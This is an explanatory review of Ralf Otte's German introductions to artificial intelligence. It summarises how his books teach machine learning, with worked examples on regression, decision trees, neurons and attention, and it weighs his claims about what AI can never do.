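# Ralf Otte's introductions to artificial intelligence for German readers

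## Which books has Ralf Otte written for general readers, and where do they stand among German introductions to AI?

Ralf Otte is a German engineer and a professor of industrial automation and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Technische Hochschule Ulm, a university of applied sciences in southern Germany. Since 2019 he has written several books that explain AI to German readers from outside the field. Two of them belong to Wiley-VCH's "für Dummies" series, the German branch of the "For Dummies" beginners' guides. *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* (2026), now in its third edition, is a textbook and the larger of the two. *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz. Risiko und Chance für Dummies* (2021) (roughly "General Knowledge: Artificial Intelligence. Risk and Opportunity") is written for laypeople. Otte also published *Maschinenbewusstsein* ("Machine Consciousness") in 2021.

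### An engineer's career

Otte became interested in AI at the end of his studies and wrote his doctorate on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple computing units. He went into industry in 1992. According to the author's note in the third edition, he managed business intelligence and data mining (the search for usable patterns in a company's data) at a large corporation for twelve years, then spent more than ten years as managing director of a mid-sized firm, carrying out AI projects for industry. He has taught in Ulm since 2015. The worked examples in his textbook, on gearbox speeds, the viscosity of a chemical product and toothpaste sales in a supermarket, fit that background.

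He also researches machine consciousness, the question of whether and how a machine could have experiences, which is unusual for someone who writes beginners' guides. He has worked on it for more than twenty years with his father Viktor Otte, an emeritus engineering professor. The list of his works in *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* includes two co-written books on data mining, a "systems theory of the mind" from 2011, and a 2020 filing at the German patent office for a method of producing machine consciousness. According to the author's note of 2021, conscious machines might arrive "in ferner Zukunft" (in the distant future). By 2026 the wording had changed to "in baldiger Zukunft" (soon). The textbook's later chapters on mind and brain draw on this research, so a newcomer should read them as the work of a participant in that research, although Otte labels his central claim there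 a hypothesis.

### The books in order

The first edition of the textbook, Otte (2019), came out on 8 May 2019 with 458 pages, 174 illustrations and 55 tables. The first of its five parts covers definitions, history and logic, the second covers machine learning and the statistics behind it, and the third covers applications and software tools. The fourth is about mind, consciousness and ethics, and the last is a short set of tips, as is usual in the series. Wiley-VCH promised that readers could follow the book with upper-school mathematics, even if they were not computer scientists.

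Otte starts in a chatty tone. On the first page of his opening chapter, *Einführung in die Thematik* (2019), he pictures the German chancellor shaking hands with a robot at the Hanover trade fair and wonders whether she would do the same with a refrigerator. A few chapters later, he takes the reader through truth tables, Gödel's incompleteness theorem (a result about the limits of formal proof) and multivariate regression.

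In the introduction to the lay book, Otte recalls that his textbook disappointed his family and friends. They could not understand it, said it had too many formulas, and asked why it was "for Dummies" at all. His wife, Marén, told him it was too hard for a layperson. He conceded that the critics were partly right. He writes that all citizens have a right to understand what AI is, because it intervenes so heavily in their lives. So he went back through the textbook, asked whether the general public needed each chapter, and looked for simpler ways to write what remained. He thanks a physician and a pharmacist for their comments on the new text. After hearing the criticism, he completely reworked the chapter on neural networks.

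Wiley-VCH published the resulting book on 3 March 2021. At 256 pages, it is just over half as long as the textbook, and Otte calls it the textbook's "little brother" (or little sister). Readers who have understood the textbook don't need the shorter book. A few optional boxes hold the remaining mathematics. Otte repeats the main claims in every part for people who read only individual chapters, and he sorts the tips at the end by audience, with separate advice for school pupils, laypeople with and without a degree, managers and politicians.

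The lay book is also more openly personal. Otte explains that AI is a science that needs mathematics, but that much of what people say about it is opinion or even belief. He therefore includes his own judgements and tells readers that they need not share them. Other insiders reach different conclusions, and "Niemand von uns hat die Wahrheit gepachtet" (none of us has a monopoly on the truth), he writes. So he advises people to read two or three books about AI, which should give them a picture that is at least not completely blurred. One of his closing tips is to read a small book on the subject every year. This is sensible advice for readers of his own books too, because a beginner cannot easily tell a standard result in statistics from a forecast about robot cars when both come from the same professor.

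*Maschinenbewusstsein* appeared in Frankfurt the same year. Otte cites it in his contribution to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zweig, Otte and colleagues, 2023), a magazine issue on AI. There he outlines his hypothesis that consciousness consists of physical states that instruments cannot measure directly.

Otte expanded the textbook in its second and third editions. The second appeared on 19 April 2023 with 512 pages. He corrected errors, updated the text and added short sections, including his ten reasons why fully autonomous driving will never work, a possible "Turing test for consciousness", and a passage on neural networks on quantum computers. The third edition followed in February 2026. Its main addition is a new chapter on language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. According to the contents list, the chapter takes up seventy pages and the index begins on page 589.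 Wiley-VCH notes in the imprint that certain AI systems were used in making the book.

Wiley-VCH has changed how it describes the book's difficulty. In 2019 the publisher wrote that Otte described the algorithms "precisely and yet simply" and that readers needed upper-school mathematics. In 2023 it kept that phrase but added that the mathematics was not strictly necessary for the core message. For the third edition it repeated this assurance but wrote that Otte describes the algorithms "as simply as possible". Otte is franker in a note to readers in that edition, where he says he knows from feedback that the book is in places harder than people hope a "Dummies" title will be. He suggests that readers without mathematical training skip the whole mathematical part and the many theory boxes, and assures them that they will still understand the rest.

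### Weak AI and strong AI

Otte distinguishes weak from strong AI in all of these books. He defines AI as the attempt to simulate rational human intelligence on machines, for people's benefit. He calls a machine that only simulates intelligence weak AI, and he counts every present system as weak, from chess programs to chatbots. Strong AI would be a machine that also had consciousness, a will or even emotions. By consciousness he means inner experiences (qualia), such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. In 2019, 2021 and 2026, he called strong AI science fiction and said that fear of it was misplaced.

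Otte would class a program that felt nothing as weak AI even if it outdid every human at every intellectual task. Other writers divide the field differently. Bernd Carsten Stahl, who wrote on ethics for the same magazine issue by Zweig and colleagues, treats "strong AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with a truly human level of intelligence, and his definition does not mention consciousness. Otte himself is not quite consistent. On the summary page of the third edition, he first describes strong AI as AI that is supposed to come close to human intelligence, and only then adds consciousness, will and emotions.

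Otte reassures readers that strong AI is unrealistic, but this leaves open how capable or disruptive weak AI may become. In the opening chapter of his 2019 book, he himself expected weak AI alone to cause grave upheavals in society and compared it with the steam engine and electricity.

His views on weak and strong AI have changed over the editions. In 2019 he saw no limits to the spread of weak AI in technology and society, although his publisher was already advertising the book with "clear limits" for the coming years. In 2026 he writes that such limits are in sight. He has become somewhat less doubtful about strong AI. In the first edition he wrote that there was no accepted theory of how to produce consciousness technically, and that even if the existing approaches were right, a machine with something like human consciousness would take decades or centuries. In the third he grants that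 rudimentary theories exist and says only that such a machine will take a very long time.

### Otte's place in German public education

Public institutions have turned to Otte to explain AI. The most visible example is his essay in the magazine issue of 14 October 2023 mentioned above, which the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (Federal Agency for Civic Education) published in its series *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* ("From Politics and Contemporary History"). At eight pages, it is the longest of the issue's seven essays. Otte ranks intelligence on a scale of eight levels and concludes that present machines can reason but cannot perceive. The essay directly before his is by Katharina Zweig, a professor in Kaiserslautern who heads a laboratory on the accountability of algorithms. She asks whether AI will replace people and explains machine learning with a decision tree for buying a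 car. The other contributors write about ethics, democracy, regulation, work and schools.

Otte had reached a different audience three years earlier, when the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology released a podcast interview with him on 29 September 2020. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter's *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* (2021) ("There is no mind in today's AI") is the transcript. The interview was the third of twelve in a research project on the suspicion that consciousness might be emerging in AI. Other guests included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the novelist Andreas Eschbach. The host, Karsten Wendland, introduced Otte as a "real engineer" who builds technology as well as talking about it, and who had led a company in Switzerland that worked on modelling consciousness. Otte agreed that he was an engineer and not a philosopher. Wendland began with Otte's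 2011 book on the mind, so he was more interested in Otte's work on consciousness than in his textbooks.

The Goethe-Institut, which promotes German language and culture abroad, also has a short, undated author page, *Dr. Ralf Otte*. It credits him with thirty years in AI, numerous projects worldwide and current work on AI methods for quantum computers. Invitations like these show that editors regard him as a competent guide, but they are not evidence for his more contested claims, especially those about consciousness.

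### Other German introductions

German readers have plenty of introductions to AI to choose from. In 2019, the year of Otte's first edition, Springer published *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How Machines Learn"). Three researchers edited the volume, and TU Darmstadt lists it among its books on cognitive science. Work also began that year on KI-Campus (2022), a free alternative to books that offers online courses, videos and podcasts on AI. The federal research ministry pays for the platform.

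Otte believes that he fills a gap. In the lay book he complains that journalists and philosophers have written many of the popular titles, and that AI comes off "too well" in them because laypeople trust the promises of enthusiasts. At least one earlier book, Lenzen's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), does not make AI look too good, although Lenzen introduces herself as someone with a background in philosophy. Over 272 pages she sets out to shrink AI to its normal size, and she tells the excited public "Kommt mal wieder auf den Teppich!" (come back down to earth). She reports no lust for power in robots or algorithms and worries instead about surveillance, profit and the concentration of power. Otte similarly remarks that people need not fear this AI but should fear its owners. Lenzen tells stories about robots and researchers and gives half of her book to the effects on science, work, war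 and private life, whereas Otte wants readers to see how the machine calculates. Some of her examples have aged, such as her observation that programs struggle to understand a complicated sentence.

Two later books are narrower. Zweig's *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does AI know that it knows nothing?") focuses on language models and on agents, programs that use such models to carry out tasks for their owners. She argues that a language model cannot summarise, compare, analyse or judge in the human sense, even when it seems to, and warns people not to give it their credit cards. Frank Jäkel, a cognitive scientist in Darmstadt, published *Die intelligente Täuschung* ("The Intelligent Deception") in August 2025. According to TU Darmstadt's *New book on AI capabilities by Frank Jäkel* (2025), he writes for a broad public, but above all for teachers who must prepare children for a future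 with AI, and argues that people are too quick to credit machines with human intelligence. The digital edition is free, while Otte's third edition costs 26.99 euros.

Otte's publisher also publishes a book for children, Schmid, Siebers and Weitz's *Künstliche Intelligenz selber programmieren für Dummies Junior* (2019). It has 134 pages, and its readers learn by programming AI themselves.

Lenzen, Zweig and Jäkel share Otte's scepticism and tell their readers that machines do less than they seem to. Otte bases his on formal logic and a theory of consciousness, and he expects readers to take in more technical material. His textbook stands about halfway between a popular book and a university course. He acknowledges this by referring readers who want to go deeper into the theory to the standard work by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose German edition runs to 1,312 pages.

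### Reviews and readers

A German bookseller's catalogue quotes briefly from two reviews of the first edition. The news site ntv wrote in November 2019 that probably no other book explained the subject in a more entertaining and understandable way. A reviewer for the website Infotechnicka liked the brief overview of software tools. Booksellers seldom quote critical passages, and ntv's praise is hard to reconcile with the complaints that Otte reports from his family and later readers.

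Eberl and Huber's *Rezensionen* (2020), an April round-up of AI books in *Physik Journal*, does not include Otte's textbook, even though Wiley-VCH publishes both the magazine and the textbook. This is weak evidence of neglect, because ten of the eleven books reviewed at length were English originals or translations from English, and the round-up left out Lenzen as well.

The editions are a better sign of demand, since a publisher has little reason to print a technical book three times in seven years if nobody buys it. In the third edition, Otte mentions that many readers emailed him, some at great length, and he thanks seven by name for corrections to the second. Wiley-VCH gives no sales figures in its descriptions of the books, so it remains unclear how many people read them or how much schools, courses or libraries use them.

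## How do the books explain machine learning?

Otte starts by defining intelligence. In the 2026 version of *Einführung in die Thematik*, the textbook's opening chapter, he calls it the sum of thinking and perceiving by which something reacts appropriately to its surroundings. Someone who wants to jump out of the window because there is a tiger on television is not reacting appropriately. A system has a low grade of intelligence if it profits from an encounter with its surroundings, or at least comes to no serious harm. It has a higher grade if it learns from a wrong reaction, adjusting itself without help and reacting properly the next time, like a thief who sees his mistake and never steals again.

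To react well, a system needs an inner model of its surroundings. Otte writes that people are born with a rudimentary one, which is enough to recognise their parents and cry for food, and that they revise it all their lives. In the 2019 version of the chapter, he wrote only that an intelligent system corrects this model by itself when it detects errors. In 2026 he added that it does so "durch Denken oder Lernen" (by thinking or learning), which are the two main parts of his account of AI.

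### Thinking and learning

Otte puts the same idea more simply in the lay book's first chapter, *Einführung in das Thema* (2021). He treats an intelligent system as a box containing a function f that turns inputs into outputs. When the system gives a wrong answer, it has to change f, and this is what he means by learning. A child who touches a glowing hotplate learns in this way. At a friend's house, the child may work out that a different hotplate is dangerous without touching it, or may touch it cautiously and learn again.

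Specialists call thinking deduction and learning induction. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If Hans always goes swimming in fine weather and the weather is fine, then Hans will go swimming. But deduction cannot supply its own starting points, and Otte concedes that people simply have to believe their axioms. Induction goes from cases to a rule, and a later case can contradict that rule. Otte's example is someone who knows that glowing charcoal is hot, tidies up a grill after the charcoal has stopped glowing, and burns a hand. The new rule is that charcoal can be hot without glowing.

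Otte thinks researchers and companies now rely too much on induction. He calls extracting knowledge from data without further thought "hochgefährlich" (highly dangerous) and says that real knowledge requires learning first and then thinking.

He also uses the definition to separate AI from ordinary software. A programmer can write enough if-then branches to make a program react sensibly, but Otte calls this "coded intelligence" and does not count it as AI, because the program cannot change itself. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since a program that draws logical conclusions from fixed rules does not rewrite those rules either, yet deduction is one of his two pillars. He could reply that such a program produces statements nobody typed in, but ordinary software, such as a payroll program, does that too.

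### The levels of intelligence

Otte divides intelligence into eight levels, which he explains most fully in his essay for APuZ (2023), the civic education agency's magazine. Level 1 is deductive. A pocket calculator, for example, handles logical expressions correctly but cannot adapt. Otte compares it with a fly that throws itself against a window pane until it dies, because it can't learn that there is no way through. Level 2 is inductive, and level 3, which he calls cognitive, combines the first two. These three levels lie on the "rational axis", and a computer can reach them because mathematics can describe them completely. The other five require consciousness and, higher up, feelings and a will. Otte says present machines have none of these.

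Otte announces five levels in the introduction to *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, and the textbook also had five in 2019. The third edition has eight, and its chapter on the levels begins with a diagram of a toilet flush as a control loop.

In the essay, Otte put the most advanced systems of 2023 on level 3 and named IBM's question-answering system Watson and ChatGPT as prime examples. He still places language models there in 2026, according to a heading in *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*. But ChatGPT is an awkward example, because a few paragraphs earlier in the essay he lists "the current chatbots" among the applications of machine learning, which is level 2. A language model gets its abilities from training on data, so in his own terms it is entirely inductive, even when the text it produces is a valid deduction. Otte's levels work better for sorting tasks than for sorting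 machines.

### Gearboxes, trees and rules

According to the page numbers in the textbook's contents list, Otte spends 40 pages on logic and then 134 on machine learning before he reaches language models.

Otte begins with a gearbox. Someone who knows how many teeth the wheels have can calculate the output speed from theory. If the casing can't be opened, it is still possible to measure the input and output speeds, plot them against each other and estimate the function that links them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inputs of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute give outputs of 510, 990 and 1,500. The straight line through zero with the smallest squared error has a slope of about 0.499, so the model predicts an output of roughly 1,248 for an unmeasured input of 2,500. This is already machine learning in Otte's sense, because the function is determined from data and then used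 to predict outputs for new inputs. In the same chapter he fits a line to toothpaste sales at different prices, and later a more flexible curve.

Decision trees, which come next, sort cases by a series of questions. The algorithm must choose which question to ask first. Otte teaches the usual criterion, information gain, which measures how much a question reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's share of the cases by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

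For example, eight batches of beer, four good and four spoiled, have an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. Asking whether the cellar was warm splits them into a warm group with three spoiled batches and one good one, and a cool group with three good batches and one spoiled one. Each group has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the question gains 0.19 bits. A question that separated good from spoiled perfectly would gain the whole bit, and the algorithm would use it first.

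Association rules have the form "if A, then B". Suppose a factory makes 100 batches of a chemical and runs 40 of them hot, and 30 of those 40 turn out thick. The rule "if hot, then thick" has a support of 30 per cent (the share of all batches that are both hot and thick) and a confidence of 75 per cent (the share of hot batches that are thick). But if 75 of all 100 batches turned out thick, the temperature made no difference. Otte gives a section to a further measure, "Interessantheit" (interestingness). Such measures help to filter out rules like this one.

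Otte calls trees and rules "symbolic" methods. People can read the result and argue with it. In the "sub-symbolic" methods that follow, the knowledge is spread over many numbers, none of which means much alone.

### What a neuron can and cannot learn

Otte asks three questions about every type of neural network: what a single neuron calculates, which neurons connect to which, and how the network sets the strengths of its connections. The simplest neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and fires (outputs 1) if the sum reaches a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes the logical AND, because it fires only when both inputs are 1.

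One such neuron cannot compute XOR, "one or the other, but not both". Otte shows failed attempts in a figure. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the neuron must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *t* must be greater than 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*. Then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1, which XOR does not allow. Geometrically, no straight line separates the two "yes" corners of a square from the two "no" corners.

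Adding a second layer makes it possible to compute XOR. In the first layer, one neuron fires if at least one input is 1, and another fires if both are. A third neuron gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and fires if the sum reaches 1.

Here a person has chosen the weights. To show how a network finds them itself, Otte uses the delta rule and has it learn addition:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input

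The error is the target minus the output. As an illustration, a neuron without a threshold starts with weights (0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1. It receives the inputs 1 and 2, and its target output is 3.

| Step | Weights before | Output | Error | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | (0.3, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.45, 0.9) |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.9) | 2.25 | 0.75 | (0.525, 1.05) |

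The error halves each time, and the weights approach (0.6, 1.2). These weights give 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, but the neuron has not learned to add, since it gives 2.4 for 2 and 1. If it also trains on this second case, again with the target 3, only the weights (1, 1) fit both cases. Repeated corrections lead to these weights, and the neuron can then add any two numbers, including ones far larger than those in its training.

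In his APuZ essay, Otte writes that a deep-learning network can never discover the general rules of multiplication by itself from numerical examples. "Never" is too strong. The little neuron will learn to multiply in the same way if it is given the logarithms of two positive numbers, with the logarithm of their product as the target, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Otte does have a point, because somebody chose the logarithms and a neuron that can only form weighted sums. Without those choices, countless functions fit the same examples, and the examples alone are not enough to determine which is right.

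The delta rule needs a target for every neuron, but neurons in the middle ("hidden") layers have none. The standard solution is backpropagation, which Otte calls the most famous learning procedure for layered networks. It calculates the error at the output, passes it back layer by layer, and corrects each connection according to how strongly it affected the result.

### "Everything that can be learned"

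On the summary page of the third edition, Otte writes that networks with three or more layers can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. He counts the input layer, so three layers means one hidden layer. He cites a 1989 paper by the mathematician George Cybenko and calls neural networks "universal approximators".

Cybenko considered sums of the form

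G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where each term is one hidden neuron and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. He proved that for every continuous function on a bounded range (every input between 0 and 1, say) and every tolerance, however small, some sum of this kind stays within the tolerance over the whole range. So Otte's sentence is correct if one adds that the range is bounded and that the network may need a great many neurons.

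The theorem is about which networks exist. It does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a few hundred measurements are enough to identify the function. It also does not cover inputs outside the range. A network of this type trained on the gearbox up to 3,000 revolutions may be badly wrong at 6,000, because the S-curves flatten out while the true line keeps rising.

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte (2021) goes well beyond the theorem, calling it the "ultimate proof" that neural networks can learn everything that is learnable at all. In his essay he says that as soon as digital data represent some function, a machine can learn it, "und zwar immer" (always). He immediately adds that nobody can learn next week's lottery numbers from past draws, and that a system that has learned to drive in a village cannot simply drive in Paris the next day. But he still treats the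 theorem as showing what a network can learn, when it only shows what a network can represent.

The textbook chapter is more careful than the slogan. Otte compares a network with 300 hidden neurons, which overfits by memorising the noise in its data, with a network of seven that fits well. The larger network can represent more functions but gives the worse model. He also has readers split their data into three parts, for learning, choosing the model and final testing. Beginners will get more practical use from this than from the theorem.

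Otte's choice of networks reflects his years in industry. He devotes several figures to self-organising maps, in which neurons are arranged on a grid and each new data point pulls the most similar neuron and its neighbours towards it. After many rounds, similar cases lie close together on the map, and an engineer can use it to look for good settings for a chemical process. Someone who mainly wants to understand chatbots can skip these maps.

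### From images to language

Otte covers image networks in only sixteen pages. He starts with convolution, in which a small grid of numbers slides across an image. At each position, the numbers are multiplied by the brightness values beneath them and the products are added. In one dimension, applying the pattern (−1, 0, 1) to the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 gives 0, 190, 190. The large values mark the edge between dark and light. Engineers used to design such patterns by hand, but a convolutional network learns its own, and its later layers combine edges into shapes and objects. Otte also includes images that these networks misclassify, some with 99 per cent confidence.

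The new chapter on language models continues from here. A network can only calculate with numbers, so each word (or piece of a word, called a token) has to become a vector, which is a list of numbers. Otte first shows an almost arbitrary assignment and then one in which words with related meanings lie close together. He draws the vectors as arrows in two dimensions, which readers can picture, although real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

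Fixed vectors are not enough, because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. The German word "Bank", for example, can mean a bench or a financial institution. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, compares the words of a passage directly with one another, a method called attention. For each word, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one word with the keys of the others, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions.

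If "Bank" scores 2 with "Geld" (money) and 0 with itself, and all other words are ignored, the usual formula turns these scores into shares of 0.88 and 0.12, so the new vector for "Bank" is mostly about money. Otte himself uses the image of a turning arrow, rotating the vector for "möchte" (would like) towards "Kino" (cinema).

To write text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Chance plays a larger or smaller part in the choice, depending on the settings, so the same question can get different answers. Otte's slow start helps here, because a reader who has followed the gearbox and the delta rule can see that a language model is also a function that training has adjusted to reduce its errors, but with billions of weights instead of two.

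Otte dates his table of interesting language models to summer 2025, and that part of the chapter has aged fastest. His figures on machine IQ also date quickly. In *Maschinenbewusstsein* he reported values of 50 to 60 at most, and for the third edition he took a newer chart from a tracking website. The explanation of vectors and attention still holds in late 2026, but it no longer covers how people use the strongest models, which they increasingly run as agents. The model plans a step, uses a tool such as a browser or a programming environment, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes continuing for hours. According to the testing organisation METR, the best models in March 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about one hour, and that task length has grown quickly since.

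No heading in Otte's chapter is about such agents. Earlier in the book, he introduces agents in the older engineering sense of programs that turn sensor readings into actions, and a reader can build on that. His account leaves out the loop of acting and checking, and the training in which developers reward a model for completing a task as well as for predicting text.

### What the lay book leaves out

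In the lay book, Otte keeps the order of the lessons and most of the examples, including the gearbox, decision trees (now with production data from a brewery), association rules, the artificial neuron and edge detection in images. He adds a picture of a network recognising traffic lights. XOR, the delta rule and self-organising maps do not appear in the book's headings, tables or captions. The book has no chapter on transformers because it dates from 2021.

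These cuts make the book easier, but without XOR, a reader has to take it on trust that networks need several layers. Without the delta rule, the reader also doesn't see how a network learns its weights. The summary page still includes the sweeping claim about universal approximation, but lay readers have less of the material that would help them judge it.

Some of the optional "Mathebox" sections are not mathematical. In one from *Einführung in das Thema*, Otte explains that a computer's operations could in principle run on cogwheels, and estimates that less than ten per cent of human intelligence rests on manipulating symbols. Readers who skip the box to avoid formulas will miss this opinion. He also lists image recognition there among the abilities that nobody can currently transfer to a machine, but seven chapters later he shows a machine doing it.

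## What do the books say AI cannot do, and do the arguments hold?

The textbook's first chapter, *Einführung in die Thematik*, ends with a box of points to remember. The 2019 version included the sentence that no limits to the spread of weak AI were in sight, but Otte deleted it from the 2026 version. On the summary page of the new edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*, he even calls some limits "unüberwindbar" (insurmountable).

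The change was gradual. The lay book of 2021, *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, already had a chapter on insurmountable hurdles, a topic Otte called especially important to him because so many books on AI leave it out. In *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?* ("Can AI have consciousness?"), the slides of a talk in Jena, Otte (2023) listed six such hurdles: AI does not understand what it does, cannot deduce all truths, cannot learn universally valid knowledge, and has no consciousness, feelings or will. He separately listed two practical hurdles, that learning systems need enormous amounts of data and that they are very often wrong outside the range of their training data. Engineers can work on practical hurdles, but an insurmountable one would hold for any program on any digital computer.

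Strictly speaking, Otte has not contradicted himself. In 2019 he was writing about how widely people would use AI, and a technology with permanent limits can still spread everywhere, as pocket calculators did. But he now also concludes from AI's limits that it is unfit for particular jobs.

### Statistics and causes

On the lay book's summary page, Otte writes that neural networks can find only statistical relationships and never causal ones. He illustrates the danger with a driving school's failure rates on two days, first together and then separately. The effect is easiest to see with two schools and invented figures:

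| | Failed on Monday | Failed on Tuesday | Failed on both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 1 of 10 (10%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 46 of 100 |
| School B | 18 of 90 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 100 |

School A has a lower failure rate than school B on both Monday and Tuesday, yet almost twice as many failures over the two days. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose the roads were icy on Tuesday, and school A sent out 90 of its 100 learners that day while school B sent only ten. A network that learns from the totals will predict more failures for school A. That prediction is sound as long as the schools keep dividing their learners between the days in the same way, but it is a bad basis for choosing a school.

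Adding the day to the data solves the problem here, but not in general. The two columns could instead stand for learners who had practised enough and learners who had not, with the schools deciding how much their learners practise. School A would then have left 90 of its 100 learners badly prepared, and school B only ten. The totals would be the fair comparison, because splitting the learners by preparation hides what school A does wrong. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the right advice is the opposite. Otte is right on this point, because nobody can tell from the table alone which case is true, and a larger network or a longer table of the same kind would not help.

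Researchers have two ways out. One is to state the causal assumptions openly, often as a diagram of arrows, and calculate from them. If only the ice distorts the comparison, one can work out how each school would have done with the same mix of days. A hundred learners took the test on each day, so each day counts for half:

School A: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

School B: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

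School A is better by ten percentage points if the assumption holds. The result would be wrong if, say, school A also attracted the more talented learners.

The other way is to run an experiment in which a coin toss decides which school each learner attends. Talent, nerves and test days then even out on average, as do differences nobody thought of. Any remaining gap is due to the schools or to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce.

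Otte acknowledges that some methods bring a statistical finding closer to a causal one. He still considers it inadmissible to infer causes from statistics, especially when nobody can back up the finding by deduction, and he adds that companies seldom pay for that work. This is too strict when the finding comes from a proper experiment. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sailors with scurvy and saw that oranges and lemons worked best. Chemists did not isolate vitamin C until almost two centuries later, so until then nobody could have deduced the result from theory.

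Whether "never" is right also depends on what a system is allowed to do. A network that only receives a finished table cannot run an experiment. An AI agent looking for a fault in a program can run a small one by changing a line and running the program again to see whether the fault disappears, and current agents do this routinely. A language model can also pass on what people have learned from medical trials, although it may repeat a mistaken belief just as fluently. Otte's warning is valuable for an analyst with a spreadsheet of sales or production data, but it no longer holds as a limit on AI in general.

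### Second-order logic

Otte's most ambitious claim, on the summary page of the third edition, is that algorithmic AI can never "selbstständig" (by itself) overcome certain problems that are as complex as second-order predicate logic. Algorithmic AI here means AI that runs as a step-by-step procedure on an ordinary digital computer. He refers readers to "Otte 2024b", which is probably *KI-Illusion und Wirklichkeit* ("AI Illusion and Reality"), a 2024 book of his that he also cites in an opinion piece for Physik Journal (2025).

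First-order logic expresses statements about all things or some things. For example, "All cats are mammals" becomes "for every x, if x is a cat, then x is a mammal". The lecture slides *Grenzen der Mechanisierung* ("Limits of Mechanisation") give two results about it. Kurt Gödel proved in his completeness theorem that a machine can derive every logical truth in first-order logic. Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given sentence is a logical truth. The two results are compatible. A machine that writes out all possible proofs one after another will eventually reach every logical truth. But if a sentence is not a logical truth, the search may go on forever, and an observer cannot tell whether a proof will still appear.

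Second-order logic also makes statements about all properties. The standard example is the principle of induction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

for every property P: if P(0), and if P(n) always implies P(n + 1), then P(n) for every n

Induction works like a row of dominoes. If the first one falls and each one knocks over the next, they all fall. First-order logic cannot express "for every property", so the principle has to be stated separately for each property that the logic can describe. The second-order principle covers all properties at once. Together with a few simple rules about counting, it describes the natural numbers so exactly that no system with a different structure fits. If N stands for the principle and these rules, a statement S about the natural numbers is true exactly when "if N, then S" is a logical truth of second-order logic.

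It follows that no algorithm can list all second-order truths. If such an algorithm existed, one could use it to decide whether any given computer program ever stops. One can number programs and their steps, so "this program stops" is a statement about numbers, and either it or its opposite is true. The list would therefore eventually contain "if N, then this program stops" or "if N, then this program never stops", and whichever appeared would give the answer. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

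Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is another form of the same limit. No set of rules that a machine can apply, that is free of contradictions and that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. Otte is therefore right about the logic, and faster computers will not remove this limit.

The theorem, though, is about covering all cases and implies very little about any single one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. The result is about functions, and a statement about all or some functions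 goes beyond what first-order logic can express about individual numbers. Gödel's theorem didn't prevent this result, because the agents needed one proof and not a method for finding every proof.

Otte might point to the words "by itself". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had human help with the central idea. But that would only be a fact about the origin of this proof, and no theorem of logic shows that a machine could not have had the idea.

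### From logic to driving and judging

In his next sentence, Otte concludes that AI is "prinzipiell ungeeignet" (unsuitable in principle) for many uses in society, such as fully autonomous driving and automated court judgments. This follows only if the job also requires solving every case, including those no algorithm can solve, and if humans can do what algorithms cannot.

Driving does not meet the first condition. Turing's and Gödel's results depend on there being infinitely many numbers. With a fixed, finite number of objects, a computer can try every possible property, since each property picks out a group of the objects and *n* objects form only 2ⁿ groups. For 20 road users, that is 1,048,576 groups. A car also only has to choose a reasonably safe speed and direction several times a second, not prove theorems about the people around it, and it can slow down or stop when the situation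 is unclear.

Courts are a better example for Otte, because a judge may not refuse to decide a case because it is too hard. But the law has rules for such cases. If the facts remain unclear, the party with the burden of proof loses, and in a criminal trial the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. It is easy to write a program that always reaches some verdict. Nobody can guarantee that the verdict will always be correct, but human courts cannot guarantee this either, which is one reason appeals exist.

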